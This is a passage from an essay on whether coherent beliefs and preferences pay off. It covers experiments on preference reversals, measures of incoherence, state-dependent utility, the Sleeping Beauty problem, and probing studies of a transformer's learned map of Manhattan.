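In the four studies that tested for costs, researchers made trades like these with participants. In one, the rate of reversals fell from 33 per cent to under 5 per cent after nine rounds. In another, all but 2 of the 54 participants had stopped making reversals after three rounds. In a third, the number of reversals did not fall, but their average cost fell by 39 per cent. Arkes and colleagues conclude that people quickly learn to avoid inconsistencies that cost them money. This happened only when participants were losing money, so the studies also support Grace's claim that avoidable losses push agents towards coherence.

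Arkes and colleagues also asked about 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for examples of costly inconsistency. They received suggestions of ten studies and thought one deserved a closer look. Participants in that study placed hypothetical bets as if two events were more likely to happen together than one of them was to happen at all. An earlier experiment had found a similar result with real money. Arkes and colleagues give these findings little weight because neither study tested whether the mistake would persist through repeated trading. That is a demanding standard, since people make many important decisions only once and can't learn from a first round.

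They acknowledge that a lack of evidence for costs is not evidence that there are none. Researchers may have thought the costs too obvious to test, or found none and not published the result. The 1,032 articles on preference reversals that didn't test for costs are not evidence either way. They also searched for "Dutch book", another name for a sure loss, only in combination with words for transitivity, so they could easily have missed experiments on incoherent credences. Most of the evidence they found concerns preferences, and shows little about whether beliefs need to be consistent.

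### Useful rules that produce inconsistent choices

Arkes and colleagues also claim that a good rule for choosing can produce inconsistent choices. One of their examples is a model by the biologists Houston, McNamara and Steer, in which an animal tries to survive the winter. The animal uses one unit of energy each period, can store up to 40 units, and starves if it runs out. It can feed in three places.

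| Place | Chance of finding 2 units of food | Chance that a predator kills it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.00001 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.00001 |

When the animal has between 15 and 38 units in reserve, it does best to choose B over A, C over B, and A over C. This makes sense if it faces the same pair of places repeatedly. With 20 units, an animal that always fed at C would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of starving before its reserves were full, so an animal choosing between A and C can safely stay at A and move to C only when its reserves run low. At B the chance of starving would be about 1.8 per cent, so an animal choosing between A and B must start building up its reserves much sooner.

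A defender of transitivity can reply that feeding at A with C available later is a different option from feeding at A with B available later. If we describe the options this way, the animal's preferences don't form a cycle. The same reply works for another example from Arkes and colleagues, a polite dinner guest who takes an apple when there are two in the basket but not when there is one, because taking the last apple is rude. Arkes and colleagues are right that we can't tell whether choices are inconsistent without knowing the agent's goals and situation. But these examples don't show that an agent can do well with preferences that remain inconsistent once we have described its options fully.

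They don't involve inconsistent beliefs either. The animal behaves as if it had accurate and coherent credences about food and predators. In another case from the same paper, consistent beliefs help an animal succeed. Male fish of one species watch rivals fight in pairs. If A beats B and B beats C, an observer can infer that A ranks above C and avoid fights he would probably lose.

### Consistent and inconsistent economists

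An agent can also suffer far more from false beliefs than from inconsistent ones. Arkes and colleagues compare someone who is 99 per cent sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and gives a 1 per cent chance that it does, with someone who is 99.9 per cent sure that it does and gives a 1 per cent chance that it doesn't. The second person's beliefs are incoherent because the probabilities add up to more than 100 per cent, but only that person would support treating patients with antiretroviral drugs. Arkes and colleagues cite an estimate that some 330,000 people died because a South African government with views like the first person's delayed treatment.

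Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), in *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, tested whether consistent people tend to have more accurate beliefs. At the annual meeting of the American Economic Association, they interviewed 133 men, 123 of them economists, about the PSA test, a blood test used to screen for prostate cancer. They chose economists partly because training in statistics should make a link between consistency and accuracy easier to find.

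The interviewer told each man that, among men in their fifties without symptoms, 5 per cent test positive and 2.5 per cent have prostate cancer. The man then estimated the probability of cancer given a positive test, and the probability of a positive test given cancer. The rules of probability fix the ratio between these answers:

P(cancer | positive) ÷ P(positive | cancer) = P(cancer) ÷ P(positive) = 0.025 ÷ 0.05 = 0.5

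The published estimates, 0.34 and 0.68, have a ratio of 0.5. So do 0.05 and 0.10, although they are badly wrong. Berg and colleagues measured inconsistency by how far the ratio of a man's two estimates was from 0.5. To measure accuracy, they asked for two other probabilities, that an American man will be diagnosed with prostate cancer in his lifetime and that he will die of it. The published figures for these were 17.7 and 2.8 per cent.

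Among the 125 men in this analysis, the correlation between inconsistency and inaccuracy was −0.042, which is practically zero. The 24 men with perfectly consistent answers were slightly less accurate than the rest. Their estimates of lifetime risk were typically wrong by a factor of about 3.5, compared with 2.5 for the other men. Inconsistency also didn't predict who had taken the PSA test, whereas a doctor's influence raised the probability of taking it by about 27 percentage points after adjustment for other factors.

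Berg and colleagues calculate that they had a 97 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of one third. The same method gives only about a 20 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1, so they could have missed a weak link between consistency and accuracy.

The design is a more serious limitation. The researchers kept men's answers about the test separate from their estimates of lifetime risk so that the measures wouldn't overlap. No rule of probability connects the two sets, so a man could correct his answers about the test without changing his risk estimates. The study therefore shows that men who handled one ratio correctly were no better informed about prostate cancer, but it doesn't show what happens to a man's beliefs when he makes them consistent. The researchers also found no positive correlation when they judged accuracy on all five probabilities they asked about,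 but that analysis still compares different men.

The study also could not measure losses, because whether a man was right to take the test depends on what he thought the treatments would achieve and how he valued their results, and the survey had little information about either.

### Measuring incoherence by guaranteed loss

In the early 2000s, Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane used the sure-loss argument to develop a measure of how inconsistent an agent is. Doubling the bets doubles the guaranteed loss, so they divide the loss by the size of the bets. They then look for the set of bets that makes this ratio as large as possible.

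An agent with a credence of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation would pay 1.20 for two tickets, one that pays 1 if the claim is true and one that pays 1 if it is false. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the agent is certain to lose 0.20. Its degree of incoherence is this loss divided by the size of the bets. If we measure size by the sum of the payouts printed on the tickets, which is 2, the degree is 0.10. With credences of 0.51 and 0.51, it would be only 0.01. If we divided by the 1.20 that the agent stakes, the first figure would be about 0.17.

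A ratio of this kind describes only the worst conflict in an agent's credences, so an agent with one conflicting pair scores the same as an agent with a thousand similar pairs. Staffel (2015), in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, considers measuring the incoherence of all an agent's credences together, either by a suitably scaled guaranteed loss or by their distance from the nearest coherent credences.

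### Corrections that improve accuracy

De Bona and Staffel (2017), in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, proved that some ways of becoming less incoherent always make an agent's credences more accurate. If we measure inaccuracy by squared error, one such way is to move the credences in a straight line towards the nearest coherent ones.

The repair robot has a credence of 0.6 in the claim and 0.6 in its negation. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5. Moving to them lowers the total squared error from 0.52 to 0.50, whether the claim is true or false.

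| Credences in the claim and its negation | Squared error if the claim is true | Squared error if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.55 and 0.55 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

Even going halfway helps, which matters for agents that can't become fully coherent. But other ways of becoming coherent don't guarantee an improvement, as the last row shows. An agent that keeps its credence in the claim at 0.6 and lowers its credence in the claim's negation to 0.4 will do better if the claim is true and worse if it is false.

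For example, the economists on average put the probability of cancer given a positive test at 0.47, and of a positive test given cancer at 0.72. The nearest consistent pair is about 0.38 and 0.76. Moving to that pair would cut the squared error, measured against the published estimates of 0.34 and 0.68, from 0.0185 to 0.0088. Someone who kept the 0.47 and doubled it to get the other answer would also be consistent, but the resulting pair, 0.47 and 0.94, has a much larger squared error of 0.0845. So De Bona and Staffel's theorem doesn't conflict with the survey, because people can reach consistent answers in ways the theorem doesn't cover.

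The guaranteed improvement is also small. If an agent's credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1 + *e*, subtracting *e*/2 from each reduces the squared error by *e*²/2. That is 0.02 when the total is 1.2, and only 0.0002 when it is 1.02. Better information can easily reduce the error more. If the claim is true, an agent with a credence of 0.7 in the claim and 0.5 in its negation has a squared error of 0.34. An equally incoherent agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 has an error of 0.52, which the correction lowers only to 0.50.

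In *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Konek discusses Staffel's later argument that nudging credences towards coherence in the right way improves their accuracy and reduces the agent's exposure to sure losses. This seems to show that the nudge makes credences better at representing the world and at guiding action, although Konek thinks the argument needs a small change.

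Better accuracy overall doesn't guarantee a better choice in every case. Suppose the repair robot's planner uses only its credence of 0.6 that the pump is faulty, that this figure matches the evidence, and that calling the engineer is worth 5.5. The robot replaces the pump, which is worth 6 on average. If it moves both of its credences to 0.5, their total squared error falls because the unused credence becomes more accurate, but the one the planner uses becomes less accurate. The robot now values replacing the pump at 5, so it calls the engineer and loses 0.5 on average.

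An incoherent agent also needs a way to learn from evidence, since conditionalization is defined only for coherent credences. De Bona and Staffel (*Updating Incoherent Credences*, 2021) extend the sure-loss argument for updating to incoherent agents and use it to derive a property that these agents' updating plans should have.

### Accurate methods that produce inconsistent beliefs

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* that agents with limited time often have to choose between accuracy and coherence in their methods of forming beliefs. A method can give more accurate answers on average than its rivals but also produce more contradictions.

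Someone judging which of two cities is larger could use a rule called take-the-best. She checks clues such as whether a city is a national capital or has an airport, starting with the most reliable, and stops at the first one that favours one of the cities. The rule is quick and often accurate, but a single clue can outweigh all the others. In a more cautious version, she keeps a running score and stops only when one city is ahead by two clues. Thorstad shows how this version can lead to contradictory judgements, using an example with three cities and five clues, where a higher value on a clue suggests a larger city.

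| Clue | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

City C leads city A by two after the second clue, so she judges C larger than A. When she compares A with B, clue 2 favours B, but the remaining clues put A ahead by two. When she compares B with C, clue 1 favours C, but B is ahead by two after the fourth clue. Her three judgements form a cycle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Take-the-best would have ranked the cities consistently, as C, B, A.

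At least one of her three judgements must be false, but a consistent ranking can get all three wrong, so the cautious rule could still be more accurate over many comparisons. Thorstad thinks it probably is, but doesn't test it. He notes that if the required lead is large enough, the rule amounts to counting all the clues equally, which often does about as well as more sophisticated statistics. But Arkes and colleagues cite a study of 51 real-world data sets in which 90 to 97 per cent of comparisons met conditions under which a rule that stops at the first useful clue gives the same answer as a weighted sum of all the clues. Consulting more clues may therefore improve accuracy less than Thorstad expects.

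Contradictions can also arise when an agent switches between methods. In another of Thorstad's examples, a shopper carefully compares two cereals, buys the better one, and then keeps buying it every week out of habit. Its price slowly rises and the box shrinks. After some months she compares them again and switches. Neither cereal has changed since the week before, so her choices in those two weeks conflict. She could have avoided this by using one crude rule every week, such as always buying the tastier cereal, but then she would never have switched to the better buy. Her beliefs conflict in the same way if she is shopping for her aunt and relies on a stored judgement about which cereal her aunt would prefer.

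Thorstad accepts results like De Bona and Staffel's, and says that they don't conflict with his argument because they compare finished sets of credences. The results show that a better set exists, but not that the agent could find it with reasonable effort. Thorstad doubts that an agent could usually apply the accurate method first and then repair any contradictions without much more effort or some loss of accuracy. It would take a moment to notice the cycle with three cities, but finding contradictions among thousands of beliefs from many different methods might take more time than the beliefs justify.

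### When an inconsistency is worth removing

Whether an agent should remove an inconsistency depends on who or what determines which options it faces. A bettor who knows about the inconsistency will choose bets that exploit it, so the agent's loss grows in proportion to the inconsistency. Suppose the agent buys a ticket on a claim and another on its negation, each at a price equal to its credence, and the winning ticket pays 1. An agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 loses 0.20 on each pair of tickets, and an agent with 0.51 and 0.51 loses 0.02.

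Ordinary choices aren't designed to exploit an agent's mistakes in this way. Suppose the pump is faulty half the time, the repair robot uses a credence of 0.6, and the value of calling the engineer varies evenly between 0 and 10 from job to job. The robot chooses wrongly only when calling the engineer is worth between 5 and 6. This happens on one job in ten, and the robot then loses 0.5 on average, so it loses 0.05 per job overall. With a credence of 0.51, it would lose only 0.0005 per job. An error one tenth the size leads to one hundredth of the loss, as with squared error. A small inconsistency can therefore be a serious weakness in a market with skilled traders but hardly matter in a workshop. However, if calling the engineer were worth 5.5 on every job, the robot with a credence of 0.6 would lose 0.5 each time.

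The agent has to compare these losses with what it would lose by finding and fixing the inconsistency. If checking its credences lost the robot more than 0.05 per job, it would do better not to check. Arkes and colleagues imagine someone with 20 beliefs about each of 150 people. Comparing every pair of those 3,000 beliefs would take 4,498,500 checks, or about 156 eight-hour days at one second each. (They say over six years, which appears to be a slip.) Checking every pair would still miss conflicts like the one in Lewis's beliefs about Princeton, since any two of those three beliefs are consistent.

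In some situations an agent can't list all the possibilities that its credences should cover. Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, argues that rules like Savage's apply only when the agent can list them, as in a lottery. He points out that Savage himself thought we couldn't plan a picnic by considering every possible future in advance. But this is a weaker objection to checking a few beliefs that bear on the same decision. A picnicker who can't foresee everything can still notice that she has packed for sunshine but chosen a spot because it is sheltered from the rain.

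An experiment could settle the dispute for a particular task by giving the same people, or the same program, the same information and method with and without a step that corrects inconsistencies. It would compare the results of their choices, taking into account the resources the extra step uses, and would need to include rare cases where a mistake does great harm. The trading experiments on preference reversals come closest, but they tested preferences between lotteries and used a trader who was there to exploit any inconsistency.

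## Whether good choices show what an agent believes

An experimenter has to find out what someone believes before checking whether those beliefs are consistent. Economists usually offer bets and, like de Finetti, treat the price a person will pay as her credence. But that price also depends on how much she would value the money if she won, and on what else she thinks depends on her decision. People with different beliefs can therefore make the same choices, including the best ones.

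### The same choices from different credences

Suppose the repair robot has a credence of 0.5 that the pump is faulty and 0.5 that something else is. Replacing the pump is again worth 10 if the pump is faulty and 0 if something else is, and calling the engineer is worth 4 either way. A second robot has credences of 0.8 and 0.2. Its utilities are the first robot's divided by 1.6 if the pump is faulty, and by 0.4 if something else is.

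| | First robot | Second robot |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in a faulty pump, and in another fault | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| Utility of replacing the pump in each case | 10 and 0 | 6.25 and 0 |
| Utility of calling the engineer in each case | 4 and 4 | 2.5 and 10 |
| Expected utility of replacing the pump | 5 | 5 |
| Expected utility of calling the engineer | 4 | 4 |

The second robot is more confident that the pump is faulty, but results matter only a quarter as much to it in that case. The two differences cancel out in every choice between acts, because each result contributes the same product of credence and utility for both robots. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the general formula. If *p* and *q* are two sets of credences with no zeros, then for any result *x* in state *s*:

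p(s) · u(x) = q(s) · [p(s) ÷ q(s)] · u(x)

An observer can therefore replace *p* with any such *q*, multiply the utilities in each state by p(s) ÷ q(s), and predict the same choices. The new utilities are state-dependent, meaning the same result can have different utilities in different states.

Savage's theorem does not by itself exclude the second robot. It gives an agent exactly one set of credences only if we assume that the agent's utilities are the same in every state, and none of Savage's axioms requires this. Two axioms come close to requiring it. The third requires an agent that prefers one result to another to keep that preference in every state, except states that make no difference to its choices. The fourth requires that the size of a prize not affect which event an agent would rather bet on to win it. The second robot satisfies both, because the axioms concern only choices and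 it chooses exactly as the first robot does. It is excluded only if we also adopt the convention of describing an agent with utilities that are the same in every state whenever we can.

### Mr Smith's bets

The economist Robert Aumann raised this problem in a letter to Savage, using the example of a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) develops the example. The operation will either cure Mrs Smith or kill her. Mr Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure, and she wants his honest opinion of her chances, so a decision theorist offers him bets on the result.

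Suppose Mr Smith thinks Mrs Smith has a 0.5 chance of surviving, but would get only half as much enjoyment from money if she died. His choices satisfy all of Savage's axioms, but they match those of a man who values money equally either way and thinks she has a two-thirds chance, so the decision theorist gives Mrs Smith the wrong figure. If Mr Smith wouldn't care about money at all after her death, he would pay nothing for a bet that pays out if she dies, and Savage's method would give him a credence of zero in her dying.

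In another version he would become more cautious if she died, so that the utility of a sum would then be its square root. This does break Savage's fourth axiom. Suppose he can bet on one of two events: that she dies, or that she survives and he wins a one-in-five draw. His credences are 0.5 and 0.1. If the prize is 100, he prefers to bet on the second event, which is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to him, against 0.5 × 10 = 5 for the first. If the prize is 9, the values are 0.9 for the second and 1.5 for the first, so he prefers the first. His bets are therefore conflicting evidence of which event he thinks more likely, although his credences are coherent.

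Baccelli argues that the axiom makes bets easier to interpret but isn't a requirement of rationality. It isn't irrational to become more cautious after a death in the family. The convention is even harder to defend, because an observer who sees only choices can't check it. Savage admitted to Aumann that the problem was serious, and said he would accept it until something better came along.

How much the problem matters depends on what the observer wants to know. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, considers a woman whose paralysed husband may recover within a year. She is indifferent about paying $10,000 for a policy that pays $100,000 if he does not recover. If money is worth the same to her either way, her credence in his recovery is 0.9. If it is worth twice as much when he recovers, her credence is about 0.82. Both descriptions predict the same insurance choices, but only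 her actual credence will help predict whether she books a holiday for next summer.

Paying her for accuracy doesn't solve the problem. Economists often ask people for a probability and deduct money in proportion to its squared error. If the wife's credence that her husband will recover is 0.5, and money is worth twice as much to her if he does, she does best to report two thirds.

### Ways to separate beliefs from utilities

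One solution is to observe an agent that can influence which state occurs. Suppose that running the machine hard beforehand raises the first robot's credence in a faulty pump from 0.5 to 0.6. To keep valuing every option as the first robot does, the second robot would need credences of 0.96 and 0.16, which add up to 1.12. So if its credences are coherent, the two robots will differ in some choice about whether to run the machine hard. Some economists have held that choices can reveal beliefs only when the agent has such influence, but Baccelli argues that agents who depart from the expected-utility rule can reveal their beliefs without it.

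Tsakas proposes asking instead about something connected with the event but which the agent doesn't care about for its own sake. Suppose the husband is in a drug trial without knowing it, and has a 50 per cent chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which he got. An experimenter can therefore use ordinary bets to find her credence that he got the drug, which might be 0.8 given that he recovers and 0.4 given that he doesn't.

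These have to average 0.5, so her credence in his recovery must be 0.25, because 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5. Her credence that he both gets the placebo and recovers is then 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Dividing by the 0.5 chance of the placebo gives 0.1, her credence that he would recover without the drug. The method still needs assumptions that we can't test from her choices, for example that she thinks the placebo has no effect. But these are easier to believe than the assumption that she values money equally whether or not her husband recovers.

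Richens and colleagues' procedure avoids the problem differently, by assuming that the agent achieves its goals nearly as often as possible, however much it values them. An agent that accepted a lower chance of success to pursue outcomes it valued more might not meet their theorem's conditions.

### Sleeping Beauty

Even if an observer knows exactly what an agent values, the agent's choices may not show what its credences are. The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga made widely known in 2000. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this in advance, but when she wakes she can't tell what day it is. What should her credence in tails be?

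In the Sleeping Beauty problem, halfers say the probability of heads is 1/2, because Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake and so has learned nothing by waking. Thirders say it is 1/3, because only one of the three possible wakings follows heads. In 100 repetitions she would wake about 150 times, about 50 of them after heads.

Both answers have odd consequences. A halfer who spreads her credence evenly over the two tails wakings gives 1/2 to heads, 1/4 to tails on Monday and 1/4 to tails on Tuesday. If she then learns that it is Monday, conditionalization raises her credence in heads to 2/3, although the coin is fair and the experimenters could have waited until Monday night to toss it. A thirder's credence in heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3 when she wakes, although she seems to learn nothing, and returns to 1/2 if she learns that it is Monday. The dispute continues in *A Nightmare for Lewisian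 Halfers* (Ackermans 2026), which argues that if Beauty has a credence of 1/2 in heads while dreaming, learning that someone has woken her should lower it.

Now suppose that at every waking she can buy a ticket that pays 1 if the coin landed tails. If the price is *x* and she always buys, she loses *x* after heads and gains 2(1 − x) after tails. Her average result is

½(−x) + ½ · 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x

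which is positive as long as the price is below 2/3. Whether she buys at the right prices depends on her credence in tails, *P*, and on how she thinks about her choice. If she considers only the ticket in front of her, she will pay up to *P*. If she expects to make the same choice at every waking and counts all the tickets, she will pay up to 2P ÷ (1 + P).

| Credence in tails | What she counts | Price limit | Effect |
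|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | This ticket only | 2/3 | Best policy |
| 1/2 | All the tickets | 2/3 | Best policy |
| 2/3 | All the tickets | 4/5 | At a price of 0.75, loses 0.125 on average |
| 1/2 | This ticket only | 1/2 | At a price of 0.60, misses an average gain of 0.10 |

Someone who sees Beauty buy at every price below 2/3 knows that she has an excellent policy, but can't tell whether her credence is 2/3 or 1/2 without also knowing her decision rule. Under causal decision theory, she considers only what this purchase brings about. Under evidential decision theory, which corresponds to Jeffrey's version of the expected-utility rule, she treats buying now as evidence that she buys at the other waking too.

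The two successful pairings may not do equally well in other problems. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) reports that when the payoffs from separate wakings simply add up, a thirder who follows causal decision theory always maximises her average payout, while a halfer who follows it sometimes doesn't. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) describes a variant in which a Beauty who follows evidential decision theory is exposed to a sure loss whatever her credence. These results give some support to pairing the thirder's credence with causal decision theory, but they test the credence and the decision rule together.

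### Whether the price should match the credence

A halfer who considers each ticket separately is open to a sure loss. On Sunday she pays 0.75 for a ticket that returns 1.50 on tails. Then, at each waking, she sells a ticket for 0.50 that pays 1 on tails. She considers each trade fair. If the coin lands heads, she wakes once, so she loses 0.75 on the Sunday ticket and gains 0.50 on the ticket she sells. If it lands tails, she wakes twice, so she gains 0.75 on the Sunday ticket and loses 0.50 on each of the two tickets she sells. She is 0.25 worse off either way.

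Some philosophers have used bets like these to argue for thirding. Bradley and Leitgeb (2006), in *When betting odds and credences come apart*, reply that Beauty's credence need not match the odds at which she should bet. An ordinary bet shows why this is plausible. Suppose a bookmaker tells a customer that if a coin lands tails, he will enter her bet on tails twice, so that she pays for two tickets and collects on both. She should pay up to 2/3 of the payout for each ticket, even if she thinks heads and tails are equally likely.

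*Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* rejects this separation of credences from odds, but denies that being exposed to a sure loss makes a halfer irrational. Rees, in *Why Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, accepts the separation and suggests that rational action depends on betting odds instead of credences. If so, Beauty can act well by relying on a number that isn't her degree of belief in anything.

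### Deciding without settling the credence

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, tries to find the right action without first deciding between halfers and thirders. He starts with Beauty on Sunday, when everyone agrees that the chance of tails is 1/2. She can work out that always buying below 2/3 gives the best average result, so she should commit to that policy if she can. When she wakes, she can follow it without needing a credence about which waking this is.

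But the policy depends on what she values. The limit is 2/3 if she adds up the gains from both wakings. She might instead care about the average gain per waking, for example if she thought of the Monday and Tuesday Beauties as two different people. Always buying would then be worth ½(−x) + ½(1 − x) = ½ − x, so she should pay at most 1/2.

If she also includes other people in the average, the limit rises again. With one other person it is 4/7 (about 0.57), and with ten it is about 0.65. An observer who inferred her credence directly from these prices would conclude that she became more confident of tails whenever she started to care about someone new.

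The same ambiguity affects selfish agents. In another version, experimenters create one person after heads and two after tails, all in identical rooms. Each person cares only about herself. If she doesn't care what happens in a world where she was never created, she should pay up to 2/3. If she identifies with whichever person exists after heads, she should pay up to 1/2. Armstrong takes this to suggest that selfishness is not a well-defined preference in such cases.

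These calculations assume that everyone makes the same decision. To include agents who differ, Armstrong defines a self-confirming linking, which is a restriction on their joint decisions that comes true if they all believe it. Two identical Beauties will decide alike whatever they believe, so they would be right to believe that they will decide alike and wrong to believe that they will decide differently. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then maximises expected utility given the linking and the ordinary chances.

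The theory still uses beliefs, including a credence of 1/2 in tails and a belief about how the other agents decide. It leaves out only credences about which waking this is or which person one is. It also turns the dispute about credences into one about values, since Beauty has to decide whether to add up her gains or average them. People may find that question easier, but they can't settle it from bets alone.

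### Two views of what a belief is

Philosophers disagree about whether there is always a further fact about what such an agent really believes. According to interpretationism, whose best-known defenders include Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, having beliefs consists in behaving in ways that those beliefs predict well, so an as-if belief that predicts well enough is a real belief. For example, someone believes that it is raining if ascribing that belief to her, along with suitable goals and other beliefs, makes good sense of what she says and does.

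Jerry Fodor defended the opposing view, that beliefs are internal states with causes and effects. For example, seeing rain produces a state in someone's brain that leads her to fetch an umbrella. *Realism and representations in decision theory* makes the related point that, in Savage-style theories, descriptions that imply the same preferences can still describe different psychologies. Economists are similarly divided. Tsakas observes that those who design methods for measuring beliefs assume that people actually have them, while those who study axioms often treat a belief as just a number in a model.

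The two sides would look for different evidence about the two repair robots. An interpretationist would look for more behaviour, such as what the robots report when asked about the pump, or whether they would run the machine hard. If no possible behaviour distinguished the robots, an interpretationist could call both descriptions equally correct, or prefer the simpler one. Someone who thinks beliefs are internal states would want an engineer to look inside. The engineer might find a stored 0.5, check that test results change it, and replace it with 0.8 to see whether the robot's choices change.

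The engineer might instead find only the values 5 and 4, with no record of the credences or utilities that produced them. An interpretationist could still ascribe a credence to the robot if doing so helped predict what the robot would do. On the opposing view, the robot wouldn't have that credence, however well it chose.

What people say about their own beliefs may be useful evidence on either view. Beauty could tell an experimenter that her credence is 1/2. Baccelli concludes that any complete solution to the problem of state-dependent utility needs evidence beyond actual choices, such as people's preferences in hypothetical situations. But what people say can conflict with what they do. In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Marley-Payne gives the example of Ben, who hears that the bridge on his way to work will be closed. Ben tells everyone that he will take the long way round,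 then sets off on his usual route.

The philosopher Tamar Gendler would say that Ben believes what he says, because what he says changes as soon as he gets new evidence, while his driving habit doesn't. Marley-Payne replies that speech doesn't always respond to evidence better than action does. A baseball fielder who watches the ball leave the bat can run to where it will land but can't say where that is. In one experiment, basketball experts who had to give reasons before predicting a result were less accurate than those who didn't. Marley-Payne therefore prefers an account of belief based on action. Some tests of language models similarly compare a model's stated probabilities with those implied by its choices.

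## When a network holds the information but acts against it

An engineer who finds a credence stored in a repair robot can change it and see whether the robot's choices change too. Researchers can run a similar test on a trained neural network, although nobody has labelled the numbers inside it. They first train a probe, a small classifier that reads one piece of information, such as a taxi's location, from the network's internal activity. If the probe works on new examples, the activity contains that information. The researchers can then alter the activity and see whether the network acts differently.

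These methods help explain why a network acts badly. Its information may be wrong, or it may have the right information but use it too little. Researchers have tried to tell these two faults apart in several experiments since 2024.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers, the type of network behind most language models, could learn a street map from directions alone. They used data on real taxi rides to represent Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of moves such as "north" or "south-west".

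The researchers trained separate networks on three kinds of route:

- 2.9 million shortest paths
- 31 million "noisy" shortest paths, calculated after randomly changing the lengths of the streets to imitate traffic
- 91 million random walks, which wander through the city.

The three networks produced valid routes for 96 to 99 per cent of new trips, and the one trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97 per cent of the time.

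Vafa and colleagues argued that making legal moves is weak evidence of an accurate map. They imagined a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, would make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

They therefore tested whether the networks were consistent. Suppose two taxis reach the same corner by different routes and are going to the same destination. The same continuations are open to both, so a network that tracks where the taxis are should accept the same ones for each. The researchers call this compression. A network that fails the test treats one situation as two, much as Ramsey's incoherent agent gives one option two values. They also tested whether a network accepts different continuations when the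 taxis' situations differ, which they call distinction.

Finally, they introduced detours by sometimes replacing a network's move with a random legal one, while making sure the taxi could still reach its destination.

| Training routes | Probe identifies the current intersection | Compression score (maximum 1) | Valid routes with 1% detours | Valid routes with 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 69% | 0% |
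| Noisy shortest paths | 92% | 0.05 | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 74% |

The network trained on random walks also scored at least 0.99 on both measures of distinction, while the other two networks scored between 0.20 and 0.37. It handled detours better, perhaps because its training routes included many odd turns. But when the researchers replaced 75 per cent of its moves with the legal move it ranked lowest, only 51 per cent of its routes were valid.

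Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. Their method added a false street only when no real street could account for a move. The map for the random-walk network had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. They also took correct routes and added random errors at the same rate as the network's. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the network's map was itself incoherent.

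### Looking for the map inside the network

In September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas argued in *World Modeling in Transformers* that the random-walk network has an accurate map after all. For each intersection, they averaged the network's internal activity over many visits and subtracted its average activity across all intersections, which gave them a characteristic signal for that intersection. By comparing the network's activity with these signals, they could locate the taxi correctly at least 90 per cent of the time for 99.6 per cent of intersections.

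They then tested whether the network used the signals. Suppose a taxi is one move south of its destination, so it needs to go north. The researchers left the written route unchanged but subtracted the signal for the taxi's intersection and added the signal for the one just west of the destination, from which it would need to go east. In 200 such tests, the network chose the right move for the new position 93 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent when the researchers used signals for random intersections instead.

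To test whether the network had also learned how the streets connect, they added the signal for an intersection, gave the network a move, and measured which intersection's signal grew most. In 76.6 per cent of 8,934 tests, the signal that grew most was the one for the intersection the move leads to.

The network also has a signal for the direction of the destination, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. When they removed it, more than 99 per cent of moves were still legal, but the success rate on trips of 18 to 32 moves fell from 94 to 23 per cent. The network therefore uses different signals to stay on the streets and to head for a destination.

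Richens and colleagues' theorem does not establish whether an agent uses its world model when it plans, but these edits are good evidence that this network does.

### How an accurate map can lead to illegal moves

The signals for more than 4,500 intersections share a small part of the network's activity, so they overlap. When the signal for the taxi's true position is weak and there is a lot of other activity, the signal for a wrong intersection can become the strongest. The network then favours moves that are legal at that intersection.

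Most of these confusions are harmless, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar signals. The network also gets its position partly from its record of recent positions, which helps it recover. An illegal move is more likely when the taxi has made many moves and is still far from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1 per cent of those in ordinary routes like the training ones, but 5.4 per cent of those in the longer trips that Vafa and colleagues used to draw their map. In the longer trips, they accounted for 57 per cent of the rides that left the street network.

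To check this explanation, the researchers pushed the network's activity towards the signal for a wrong intersection. With the strongest push, the network made an illegal move 48 per cent of the time, and all of these moves would have been legal at the wrong intersection.

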